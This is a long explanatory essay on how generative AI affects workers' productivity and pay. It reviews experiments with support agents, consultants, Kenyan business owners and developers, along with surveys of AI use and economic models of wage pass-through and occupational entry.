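The same can happen within an occupation. At a law firm, junior lawyers draft memos and partners look after clients. If both write a memo in an experiment, AI may help the junior more. But memos take up more of the junior's normal work, so AI may threaten more of the junior's job. This objection is weaker for the study by Cui and colleagues, in which developers did the normal work of their level. Newer developers seemed to gain more there too, although that difference could be due to chance.

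Lichtinger's other main objection is that an experiment measures the output of people who already have the job, so it can't detect a firm's decision to do without a worker or never to advertise the position. Cui and colleagues met a version of this problem when Accenture abandoned another Copilot experiment after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. The layoff may have had nothing to do with AI, but a productivity gain among the remaining developers would not help those who lost their jobs.

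According to GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US*, the MIT economist David Autor has praised results of this kind as support for the idea that AI could raise middle-class wages. Optimists can also fairly argue that if weaker workers gain most, they become better value for an employer. Suppose that pay in the five-group company matched output before AI and has not changed since. The lowest group now produces 1.35 units of output per unit of pay and the highest group 1.02, so a manager who had to cut costs would do better to start with the highest group. But this argument works only if the two groups can do the same tasks. Lichtinger's own research with a co-author also found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment and largely spared senior staff.

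The Argentine experiment partly addresses the objection about different jobs, because it compared people who would often do different work. One of its researchers argues in Arab News' *Will AI level up skills* that AI could let people with little formal training do tasks that used to require a lot of it. Lichtinger himself sees some grounds for optimism, because easier entry into well-paid occupations could narrow pay gaps.

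A little evidence also comes from a real labour market. UX Tigers, a website about user-experience design, describes a 2026 analysis by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of more than two million contracts on Upwork, where clients hire freelancers for short jobs. The analysis found that credentials and reputation now count for less when clients choose whom to hire. That should help newcomers get work, though we can't tell from this whether the work pays as well as it did. Cruces and colleagues likewise don't treat their own results as a prediction about wages or inequality in the economy.

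The optimists' case also depends on employers wanting the worker as well as the software. Noy and Zhang's results aren't encouraging, because a client who needed only those press releases could have got the same quality from ChatGPT's raw output. The task in Argentina left people more to do. Only about 13% of the less educated participants with access to the assistant reached the top range of scores, and among those who used it, differences in how they used it accounted for nearly half of the variation in scores. It is not known whether this would still be true with a current model.

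## Experiments in which AI helps some and harms others

In most of the experiments that narrowed the gap between workers, a customer or a researcher set the problem and the AI produced a nearly finished answer. Business owners have to decide for themselves what the problem is and which advice to follow. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI adviser on business owners in Kenya, and the weaker businesses did worse with it than without it.

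### An adviser for small businesses

The 640 owners had signed up through Facebook adverts. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year, and the businesses ranged from fast-food joints to poultry farms. A randomly chosen 322 owners got an AI adviser on WhatsApp. The adviser ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and answered each question with three to five suggestions. So that both groups received some help, the other 318 got links to business guides, which such owners rarely use. Owners reported their revenue and profit three times before the adviser was introduced and four times in the two months afterwards, and 97% of them completed every survey.

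Otis and colleagues combined revenue and profit into one index and split the owners at its median before the experiment. They had registered this comparison in advance, so they weren't searching the results for a group that AI had harmed. The table gives the effects from the working paper in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Businesses | Effect | Range | Rough equivalent in revenue or profit |
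|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | +3% to +4% |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | +15% |

The small overall effect is therefore the average of a loss in one half and a larger gain in the other. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and a possible gain of over 15%.

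The loss is more certain than the gain. After correcting for having tested several effects, Otis and colleagues report p-values in their online appendix of 0.02 for the weaker half, 0.09 for the stronger half and 0.02 for the difference between them. The gain among strong businesses could therefore be due to chance, partly because their revenue varies so much. The evidence is fairly strong that the adviser hurt weak businesses on average and did less for them than for strong ones. However, all these findings rely on owners' reports of their own finances, and the results are weaker on a logarithm-like scale, which Otis and colleagues consider unsuitable for these data.

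The overall result rules out an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations from using the adviser, which is about the largest effect in earlier experiments with AI, but it doesn't rule out a modest average gain.

Some weak businesses probably gained and some strong ones lost. Otis and colleagues used machine learning to predict which owners the adviser would help and which it would harm. The adviser lowered performance by 0.27 standard deviations in the half with the worse predictions and raised it by 0.35 in the other half. About a third of the businesses in the half with the worse predictions had been strong. So some gains and losses were larger than even the separate averages for weak and strong businesses show.

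### Which advice the owners followed

The weaker owners don't seem to have used the adviser less or asked it worse questions. 88% of them asked at least one question, compared with 84% of the stronger owners, and the average user got about two dozen suggestions. Otis and colleagues trained a computer model to tell whether an owner's business was weak or strong, and it did no better than guessing, whether it used the owner's questions or the adviser's answers.

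The owners did differ in how they changed their businesses. Weaker owners with the adviser were more likely to report discounts or advertising, which reduce profit if they don't bring in enough customers. Stronger owners were more likely to describe changes specific to their business. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* mentions an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that sold cold drinks to waiting customers. It concludes that the stronger owners had the judgement to pick the good advice.

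This explanation is less certain than the difference it is meant to explain. In a February 2024 version of the paper, Otis and colleagues instead proposed that weaker owners asked about harder problems, such as a shop close to bankruptcy. The evidence for that was borderline (p = 0.10 when each owner counted once), and they later replaced that explanation.

The figures on discounts and advertising don't fit the newer explanation perfectly either. Among the weaker owners, 41% of those without the AI adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with about 53% of those with it. Among the stronger owners, the shares were 55% without the adviser and about 50% with it. Strong owners without AI were therefore at least as likely to mention them as weak owners with AI. Discounts may still have hurt the weaker businesses, perhaps because they had thinner margins, but in that case poor judgement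 wasn't the only problem. Stronger businesses may also have had more money to carry out the better ideas. The experiment sorted owners by revenue and profit, so it can't separate the effect of judgement from that of money or a good location.

### Consultants who gained on one task and lost on another

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and his co-authors found both gains and losses among people who were all highly skilled, in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a large management consultancy. Their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, came out as a working paper in 2023 and in a journal in 2026. Each consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do the main task with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training course on how to use it.

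About half of the consultants had to invent a new shoe and plan its launch, in 18 steps that included a press release and a memo to staff. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at this. Compared with consultants without AI, those with it completed 12% more of the steps and worked 25% faster. Their quality grades were 30% higher, or 34% higher if they had taken the course.

*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (HBS AI Institute, 2026) reports that AI users in the bottom half on the first task improved by 31% and those in the top half by 11%. (One Useful Thing, the newsletter of co-author Ethan Mollick, gave an earlier figure of 43% for the lowest scorers.) The pattern resembles the one in the support-agent study, but these percentages compare each group's second score with its first and leave out the consultants without AI. People who do badly on one task partly through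 bad luck tend to do better on the next, with or without help, and lucky people tend to do worse. Across all three groups, consultants who scored one point higher on the first task scored only 0.17 points higher on the second, on average. Because first scores predicted second scores so weakly, the difference between 31% and 11% probably exaggerates how much more AI helped the weaker consultants.

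The other consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interview notes held details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance.

| Group | Correct answers | Coherence of the advice, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
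| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training course | 60% | 7.3 |

Leaving sampling error aside, GPT-4 without the course must have harmed at least 14% of its users, who would have got the case right on their own. The course may have made things worse, although the difference between the two AI groups is only marginally significant (p = 0.08). Graders who hadn't been told the right answer found the AI users' advice more coherent and persuasive, even when it was wrong. A manager who judged the consultants by their reports might well have concluded that AI had helped them.

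The average loss of 19 percentage points comes from a single case that the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would fail, so it doesn't estimate AI's effect on consulting in general. But it shows how much an average depends on the choice of tasks. A firm that tested only the shoe task would have found large gains and missed the losses. The main analysis of the brand case doesn't separate weaker from stronger consultants, so it is unclear who lost most.

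### Students who taught themselves

Anand and Idan ran their experiment with 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates. The students spent at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the others could use anything except language models.

In the exam afterwards, students with ChatGPT earned an average of 56% of the available points, and the others earned 48%. Scores within each group varied by much more than this 8-point gap, with standard deviations of 26 points with ChatGPT and 23 without. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, almost 40% of the students with ChatGPT did worse than the average student without it. That doesn't mean ChatGPT harmed them, since they might have done worse still with textbooks and videos. The slightly larger spread with ChatGPT could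 easily be due to chance.

Students who were better at using AI generally gained more from ChatGPT, and beginners gained more than advanced students only if they had this skill. Anand and Idan describe their measure of the skill inconsistently, in one place as the students' own assessment and in another as an inference from their behaviour. Students without ChatGPT also dropped out more often (20, against 9 with it), so the two groups that sat the exam may have differed in more than their access to ChatGPT.

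### Why the pattern reversed in Kenya

Here are the main experiments from this section and the previous one side by side.

| Experiment | AI | Who chose the problem | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agents | GPT-3 | Customers | Newer and weaker agents |
| Noy and Zhang's writers | GPT-3.5 | Researchers | Weaker writers |
| Consultants, new shoe | GPT-4 | Researchers | Probably weaker consultants |
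| Consultants, brand case | GPT-4 | Researchers | AI users lost on average |
| Kenyan owners | GPT-4 | Owners | Stronger businesses; weaker ones lost |
| Anand and Idan's students | Free ChatGPT | Researchers set the topic, students the questions | Students skilled with AI |
| Argentine adults | GPT-4.1 | Researchers | Less educated people |

The age of the model can't explain the reversal by itself. The consultants and the Kenyan owners both used GPT-4 in 2023, and weaker or less educated people gained most with both older and newer models. A better model could still change the result by giving bad advice less often. The Kenyan study suggests giving an AI adviser more information about the business, such as its finances and competitors, so that it can filter out unsuitable ideas itself. Owners with poor judgement would then receive fewer bad suggestions.

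Perhaps it matters more whether people can check the AI's answer. A support agent can read a suggested reply and often see whether it makes sense. An owner who cuts prices may have to wait weeks to find out if it worked, and might still mistake a bad idea for a slow month. This probably explains part of the Kenyan result. But an answer that can be checked is safer only if people check it. The consultants had all the information they needed to check GPT-4's answer to the brand case, and most of those without AI used that information correctly. The AI users spent 18–30% less time on the case.

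Otis and colleagues put the most emphasis on people's freedom to choose which of the AI's suggestions to follow. They argue that on a narrow task the suggestions tend to be either mostly good or mostly bad, so the choice matters little, but on an open-ended problem they are mixed. Suppose an adviser makes five suggestions that would change a shop's profit by −10%, −5%, 0%, +5% and +10%. An owner who recognises the best one gains 10%, an owner who chooses at random gains nothing on average, and an owner who prefers the worst one loses 10%. If all five suggestions would instead raise profit by between 5% and 15%, even the worst choice would help.

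The example also shows that weak businesses lose on average only if their owners choose worse than at random or the suggestions are bad for such businesses on the whole. Just the first is a matter of judgement, and we can't tell from the experiment which happened.

Freedom of choice still seems the best explanation for why strong and weak businesses moved in opposite directions. But AI can do harm without that freedom, since the consultants in the brand case had no say in their problem. The Kenyan experiment also differs from the others in measuring revenue and profit, which depend partly on customers and competitors, rather than people's own work or exam answers. And its weak businesses weren't necessarily run by weak workers.

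A better test would take similar people and randomly vary how much they have to decide for themselves. Anand and Idan did something close to this with beginners who used ChatGPT. Those given a list of topics to study, in a recommended order, scored 45% on average, compared with 38% for those who had to decide what to study themselves. The standard deviation was 14 points with the list and 22 without it, and the list seemed to help most those who were least skilled with AI. This fits the idea that too much freedom holds weaker users back, but the evidence is weak, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10. An extra hour of study a day made no measurable difference.

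The experiment by Cruces and colleagues, published in August 2026, used a newer model than the Kenyan experiment did, but it gave all participants the same kind of task. Its less educated participants gained most, though they might not have if they had first had to work out what to ask, as the Kenyan owners did.

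## Averages over workers who use AI and workers who do not

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave people an AI tool and a task to try it on. In an ordinary workplace many people never open one, and their gain of zero counts in the average too. The mean gain over all workers is

mean gain = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours that AI affects × gain in those hours.

Suppose that 40% of workers use AI for tasks that take up a quarter of their hours, and that it cuts the time those tasks take by 20%. Each user then saves 5% of her hours, and the mean saving across all workers is 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 2%. But the median worker saves nothing, because 60% of workers don't use AI.

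Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, apply the same idea task by task:

gain in output = Σ ωₜ × aₜ × gₜ,

where ωₜ is task t's share of all work, aₜ is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and gₜ is the gain when they do. Adding up by task matters if people use AI most where it helps most. Suppose there are two equally common tasks. On one, 80% of people use AI and gain 10%, and on the other, 10% use it and gain 2%. The sum is 4.1%. Multiplying average use (45%) by the average of the two gains (6%) would give only 2.7%.

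### When the median jumps

The median saving across all workers can jump when the share who use AI passes half. The table compares users who all save 5% of their hours with users whose savings range evenly from 0% to 10%. The mean is the same in both cases.

| Share using AI | Mean saving | Median if every user saves 5% | Median if savings range from 0% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
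| 49% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 51% | 2.6% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 3.0% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 4.0% | 5% | 3.8% |

In the first case, the median rises from zero to 5% when another one in fifty workers starts using AI. Hardly anybody's work has changed, but the median has gone from below the mean to about twice the mean. In the second case, the median rises slowly because the middle worker is at first one of the users who gain least. The second case is more realistic because real savings vary a lot.

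### How many workers use AI

Whether more than half of U.S. workers use AI depends on the survey question. Bick and colleagues asked nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026 whether they used generative AI for their job. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) covers 11 job tasks and defines AI broadly enough to include voice recognition. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 1,533 people by an advocacy group and the pollster Ipsos, measure how often people use AI. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) gives similar figures from the American Job Quality Study, a survey of more than 17,000 workers.

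| Use of AI at work | Share of US workers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 16% | Gallup, August 2026 |
| At least weekly | 28% | Chalfant, October 2026 |
| At least weekly | About 30% | Groundwork Collaborative, June 2026 |
| A few times a week or more | 32% | Gallup, August 2026 |
| In the last week | About 39% | U.S. Census Bureau, March 2026 |
| "For your job" | 45% | Bick and colleagues, May 2026 |
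| At least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup, August 2026 |
| Ever, for any of 11 tasks | 55% | U.S. Census Bureau, March 2026 |

The bureau found that 55% of workers had used AI at work and that 70% of those had used it in the last week, which together give the 39%. Because this is less than half of workers, the median worker saved no time with AI that week. The median employee counts as an AI user under Gallup's loosest definition, but may have used AI only three times this year.

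These figures all come from people reporting their own use, so they omit any use that people didn't notice. Bick and colleagues treat their 45% as a lower limit, since someone who accepts a writing suggestion in her email may not think of it as generative AI.

### Who uses it

In the Groundwork survey, half of workers without a college degree who earned less than $50,000 never used AI at work, while 80% of college graduates used it at least occasionally. Among white-collar workers, 54% used it at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) cites a poll of American and British workers in which more than 60% of high earners used AI daily, compared with 16% of lower earners. The U.S. Census Bureau found that 46% of workers with a bachelor's degree had used AI to interpret, translate or summarise information, compared with 16% of those with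 no education beyond high school.

Use varies even more between occupations. These are some of the rates that Bick and colleagues found.

| Occupation | Share using generative AI at work |
|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87% |
| Chief executives | 80% |
| Software developers | 79% |
| Janitors and building cleaners | 14% |
| Licensed practical nurses | 10% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% |
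| Animal caretakers | 5% |

Receptionists rank near the bottom in AI use, although much of their work involves information. Exposure scores tend to overpredict AI use in clerical work. For example, 17% of medical secretaries use AI, compared with a predicted 61%, according to Equitable Growth's research summary *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Privacy rules may be one reason for the gap. Exposure explains between 5% and 53% of the differences in use between occupations, depending on the score.

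These gaps in use can reverse the pattern from experiments in which weaker workers gained most. Suppose AI raises a lower-paid worker's output by 10% if she uses it and a higher-paid worker's by 5%. If 20% of lower-paid workers and 60% of higher-paid workers use it, the lower-paid gain 2% on average and the higher-paid gain 3%. Imas (2026) argues in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that roughly this has happened, because experiments give everyone in the AI group a similar chance to use the tool, while in practice people who already have an advantage use it more.

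Bailey mentions a survey of 81,000 users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in which the largest reported gains were at both ends of the pay scale. Low-paid people who use AI may therefore gain a lot, but a survey of users can't show how few low-paid people use it.

Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) found that 52% of weekly AI users have a "quality job", one with features such as fair pay and a predictable schedule, compared with 32% of those who never use AI. This does not establish that AI gave its users better jobs, because people in such jobs may have more use for AI or more freedom to try it. In a Danish survey, the workers who took up ChatGPT were already earning more before it existed.

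An occupation's average can be misleading too. In 60% of occupations, weighted by size, fewer than half of workers use AI, so the median worker doesn't use it. Bick and colleagues also found that some workers use AI for many more tasks than others who do similar work. Age, sex and education explain little of this difference. Experience with AI seems to matter more, since people who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. If that is because they have learned how, AI use within each job should grow as more people gain experience.

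### Heavy and light users

Counting users treats someone who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as someone who works with it all day. The Census Bureau asked people who had used AI in the last week how many more hours they would have needed without it.

| Time saved in the last week | Share of that week's users | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|
| More than four hours | 15% | 6% |
| Three to four hours | 15% | 6% |
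| One to two hours | 31% | 12% |
| Less than an hour | 25% | 10% |
| None | 10% | 4% |
| AI cost them time | 3% | 1% |

Only about a third of all workers saved any time. If the top group saved six hours, the bottom group lost one, and users in the other groups saved the midpoint of their range, the mean saving was roughly two hours per user, or about 45 minutes across all workers. The 6% of workers in the top group account for around 45% of the total, though that share depends on the assumed six hours.

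The gap between heavy and light users may be growing. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, followed more than 30,000 American employees from 2023 to early 2026. The share using AI frequently rose from under 10% to over 27%, and since 2024 the growth has come mainly from occasional users becoming frequent ones, not from new users. Just over 40% of senior leaders were frequent users by early 2026, about twice the share among employees who don't manage anyone. Bick and colleagues, however, found that the share of workers using AI kept growing while the average user's weekly hours with it stayed flat. Both findings could be true if some existing users became heavy users while new, light users pulled the average down.

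AI companies' records can't show how use is spread across the workforce, because they leave out everyone who doesn't use the product, and conversations in chat logs are often assigned to the wrong kind of work. Small studies suggest that even close colleagues differ widely in how much time AI saves them. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed transcripts from seven of its own technical staff who worked with Claude Code, a coding agent. The estimated time savings on those tasks ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These estimates are closer to upper limits on productivity gains than to the gains themselves, because people also give the agent work they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do.

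### Most firms report no gain yet

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

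Even if every firm without AI is among the 89% with no reported effect on productivity, the rest of that group, 58% of all firms, uses AI. That is at least 84% of the firms that use AI, so the median is zero among them as well. If the remaining 11% of all firms had each gained 5%, the mean gain across all firms would be about 0.6%.

"No effect" may sometimes mean an effect too small to notice. The 45 minutes per worker in the Census figures is about 2% of a forty-hour week, and sales per employee can easily change by more than that from year to year for other reasons. The survey also took place about a year ago and covered an earlier period, when AI was much less capable.

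Imas describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of 100,000 engineers at 500 firms, which helps explain why some firms benefit and others don't. Engineers completed tasks 8.7% faster after their firms bought AI coding tools, even though only about half of the engineers had started using them 18 months later. Output rose at firms that sell software but not at firms that use it only internally, such as a retailer maintaining its website. A retailer presumably needs a limited amount of work on its website, while a software company can sell additional features.

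The executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% on average over the next three years, and by 2.25% in the United States. Those at larger and higher-paying firms expected more, so if they are right, the gains will remain uneven.

### Reported and measured time savings

Workers are much more positive about AI than executives. Gallup found that 65% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI thought it had improved their productivity. The Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality* reports that 81% of people who had used generative AI agreed that it saved them time. Both groups could be right, since a worker can save an hour without her firm selling more. But workers may misjudge the time saved, because they must guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

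In early 2025, METR tested how well 16 experienced open-source developers could judge AI's effect on their speed. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have since improved so much that the slowdown no longer applies. The error of roughly 40 percentage points is still a reason to be careful with self-reports, although a study of 16 people doing one kind of work can't establish how large the error is elsewhere.

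METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

METR thinks that the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. Suppose a developer has four tasks that AI shortens from 4 hours to 3.6 each, and a fifth that it shortens from 20 hours to 2. AI saves her 54% of her time across all five tasks, but if she holds back the fifth, the measured saving is 10%. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.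 Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to record how long each task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated an average speed-up of 6% in the new data, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. The developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even if their estimates of how much it helps are unreliable. The developer who gained most had an estimated speed-up of 25%.

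Even an accurate measure of time saved can overstate the gain in value. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work only by a factor of 1.4 to 2. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day, but that saves her nearly a day of work only if she would have built the chart without AI.

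These doubts affect the mean more than the median. If every user in the Census survey had overstated her saving by half, the mean would be too high by half. The median for that week would still be zero, because most workers hadn't used AI.

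## Why higher output need not raise a worker's pay

A worker who saves time with AI and fills that time with useful work produces more per hour, but her pay may not rise. Economists use the term pass-through for the share of a productivity gain that reaches the worker as higher pay. If she produces an extra $10 worth of work an hour and her hourly pay rises by $4, the pass-through is 40%.

Her employer won't pay her more for long than she adds to the firm's revenue, and she won't stay for much less than she could earn elsewhere, which economists call her outside option. Bargaining power decides where her pay ends up between the two:

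pay = outside option + bargaining share × (revenue she adds − outside option).

Suppose a worker adds $40 an hour to her firm's revenue and could earn $24 at another firm. If her firm pays her that $24 plus half of the difference, she earns $32 an hour. Now suppose AI raises the revenue she adds by 25%, to $50.

| What else changes | Her hourly pay | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because only her employer has the tool | $37 | 50% |
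| Other firms buy the tool too and would now pay her $30 | $40 | 80% |
| Her bargaining share drops from a half to a quarter | $30.50 | Below zero |
| A newcomer with the tool could do the same work for $26 | $26 at most | Below zero |

In a perfectly competitive labour market, other firms would bid for her until she earned the full $50. Real labour markets are less competitive than that. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024) attributes slow wage growth in the United States to policy decisions that gave employers too much power, such as letting the federal minimum wage erode, and argues that technology had little to do with it. The table supports part of this argument, since the same tool can raise or lower her pay depending on her bargaining position. But the last row shows that technology can also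 weaken that position by making her easier to replace.

Whether a worker benefits also depends on who controls the tool. A freelance translator who uses AI to finish a $200 job in four hours instead of five earns $50 an hour rather than $40, at least until competitors with the same software cut their prices. An employee on an hourly wage doesn't automatically earn more. She may be able to use the time saved to rest, as many of the Korean workers surveyed by Suh and Oh seem to have done, but this is harder if her employer runs the software and can see how long each job takes.

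### When customers get the gain

So far, the firm has sold the extra output at the old price. Now suppose that output per hour rises by 25% across a whole industry and competition makes prices fall in step with costs. Suppose also that labour is the only cost and hourly pay hasn't changed yet. Each unit takes 20% less labour, so its price falls by 20%. An hour of work then brings in the same revenue as before (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Customers have received the whole gain through lower prices, so there is no extra revenue to raise workers' pay.

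Whether the industry needs more or fewer hours of work depends on the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If this elasticity is a constant d, sales change by a factor of 1.25^d and hours by a factor of 1.25^(d − 1).

| Elasticity of demand | Sales | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (inelastic) | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | No change |
| 2 (elastic) | +56% | +25% |

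Demand for tax returns is probably inelastic, since few people would buy more of them at a lower price, while demand for software may well be elastic. The outcome is worse for workers if labour is only part of the cost. If labour makes up 60% of costs, prices fall by 12% rather than 20%, and hours fall by 15% when demand is inelastic and rise by only 3% when it is elastic. If firms don't cut prices at all, they sell the same amount with 20% fewer hours and keep the savings as profit.

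Pay then tends to follow hours. Firms that need more hours have to attract people from other jobs, while a drop in hours leaves more workers competing for less work. How far pay moves depends on how easily people can change occupation. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, derive a formula for the change in an occupation's pay relative to pay elsewhere. In approximate percentages,

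change in relative pay = (s − d) / (s + m − 1) × change in relative cost.

Here d is again the elasticity of demand, s measures how easily machines can replace workers in the occupation, and m measures how easily workers move between occupations. When AI makes the occupation's output cheaper, the occupation's relative pay falls if s is larger than d and rises if s is smaller. The change in pay is smaller when m is larger.

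Carpena and Galle estimated mobility from changes in Americans' occupations between 2000 and 2007. For moves between routine and non-routine work, m was 5.4 among workers under 33 and 1.4 among those over 46, although the estimate for the younger group is imprecise. With s = 2, d = 1 and a 10% fall in relative cost, relative pay in the occupation would fall by 1.6% if everyone were as mobile as the younger group and by 4.2% if everyone were as mobile as the older group.

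### Which tasks the machine takes

AI can also change how many people are qualified for a job. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) argues that automation's effect on pay depends on which of a job's tasks it removes. Most jobs combine expert tasks, which require training, with simpler ones. If machines take over the simple tasks, expert tasks make up more of the job, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. Pay falls if machines take over the expert tasks, because more people can then do the job.

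Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks to deal with problems such as accounts that didn't match. Scanners and stock-management systems took over the harder work of tracking and pricing, leaving inventory clerks to count and shelve stock. The table shows what happened in the United States, with pay adjusted for inflation.

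| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Change | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Inventory clerks were the better-paid group in 1980 and earned about a third less than accounting clerks by 2018.

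Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured the expertise each task required by how specialised the words in its description were. Where an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, pay rose by about 18%, and employment tended to fall.

The number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because customers did not want much more bookkeeping when it became cheaper. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that this explanation is plausible, but their model rules it out by assuming that demand is elastic. Weak demand alone should have lowered the clerks' pay, but their pay rose. A bigger problem is that the 39% rise in average pay comes from comparing different groups of people. If the least expert clerks left, average pay would have risen by more than the pay of those who stayed.

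In a later essay on AI, *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) point out that the same task can be simple for one worker and expert work for another. AI coding tools relieve senior software engineers of routine code, so their pay should rise. But writing basic code was the main skill junior engineers had to sell, so the theory predicts lower starting pay and possibly more people entering the profession. The prediction about entry looks doubtful so far, because Lichtinger and a co-author found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment. The theory assumes that people in the occupation still have to do the remaining tasks. That assumption fails if a firm can give a junior engineer's remaining tasks to a senior one.

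### Four models of who gains

Several economists have built these forces into models of the whole labour market. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) assume that AI can speed up a task for everyone, take it over completely, or make it easier, so that less skilled people can do it well. They estimated how skills affect pay from the careers of Americans surveyed since 1979, and had language models rate what AI could do to each of 19,530 job tasks. In the middle of their three scenarios, AI saves a quarter of working time on average and can take over 22% of tasks.

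Average pay then ends up 28% higher than it would be without AI. (An earlier version of the paper, covered in Fox Business' *AI raises average wages by 21% and substantially reduces wage inequality*, had a lower figure.) Inequality also falls, with the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th dropping by 24%, for example from 5 to 3.8. Nearly all of the rise in average pay comes from faster work and automation. Easier tasks lower the average by 3%, because people learn less from doing them, but without them inequality would rise slightly instead of falling.

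The 28% gain in average pay assumes that everyone can adopt AI at no cost. Althoff and Reichardt also tried a version in which adoption costs 22% to 28% of a worker's output, with the highest cost for the slowest learners. They chose these costs to match how unevenly people use AI at work. Average pay then rises by only 0.3%. The pay ratio still falls by 15%, which probably means that high earners would earn less than without AI. The 0.3% may be too pessimistic because adoption should get cheaper over time, but almost the entire average gain depends on assuming that adoption is free.

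Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, also expect easier entry to narrow pay gaps, but in their model larger productivity gains in well-paid jobs outweigh it. An occupation's pay changes by approximately

[(d − 1) × productivity gain − newcomers] / (d + r),

where "newcomers" means the newly qualified people who would take the job at its current pay, as a share of its workforce, and r is how strongly the number of people willing to do the job responds to pay. With d = 2 and r = 1, a productivity gain of 20% raises pay by about 7% if nobody new qualifies. If newcomers equal to 20% of the workforce would join, pay doesn't change, and if the figure is 40%, pay falls by about 7%. When d is 1, productivity gains don't raise pay at all, for the same reason as in the example where prices fell in step with costs.

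Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that AI could cut working time by 17% in the average occupation, and by more in expert ones. AI also enlarges the pool of people qualified for a job, but the size of this effect varies widely between occupations. For example, AI could automate around 30% of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers. The share of the workforce able to work as a teaching assistant rises by almost 30 percentage points, because AI takes over expert tasks such as grading. The share able to work as an aerospace engineer hardly changes, partly because so few people come close to qualifying. The most expert occupations therefore get large productivity gains with little new competition, and inequality between occupations rises overall. In a separate calculation that includes only the effect of easier entry, inequality between occupations falls by about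 9%, and around 80% of that fall takes nine years.

Some evidence suggests that AI is already making occupations easier to enter. Althoff and Reichardt found that since ChatGPT's release, employers have asked for less expertise in job adverts for the occupations that AI should simplify most. But this doesn't show whom employers hire or what they pay.

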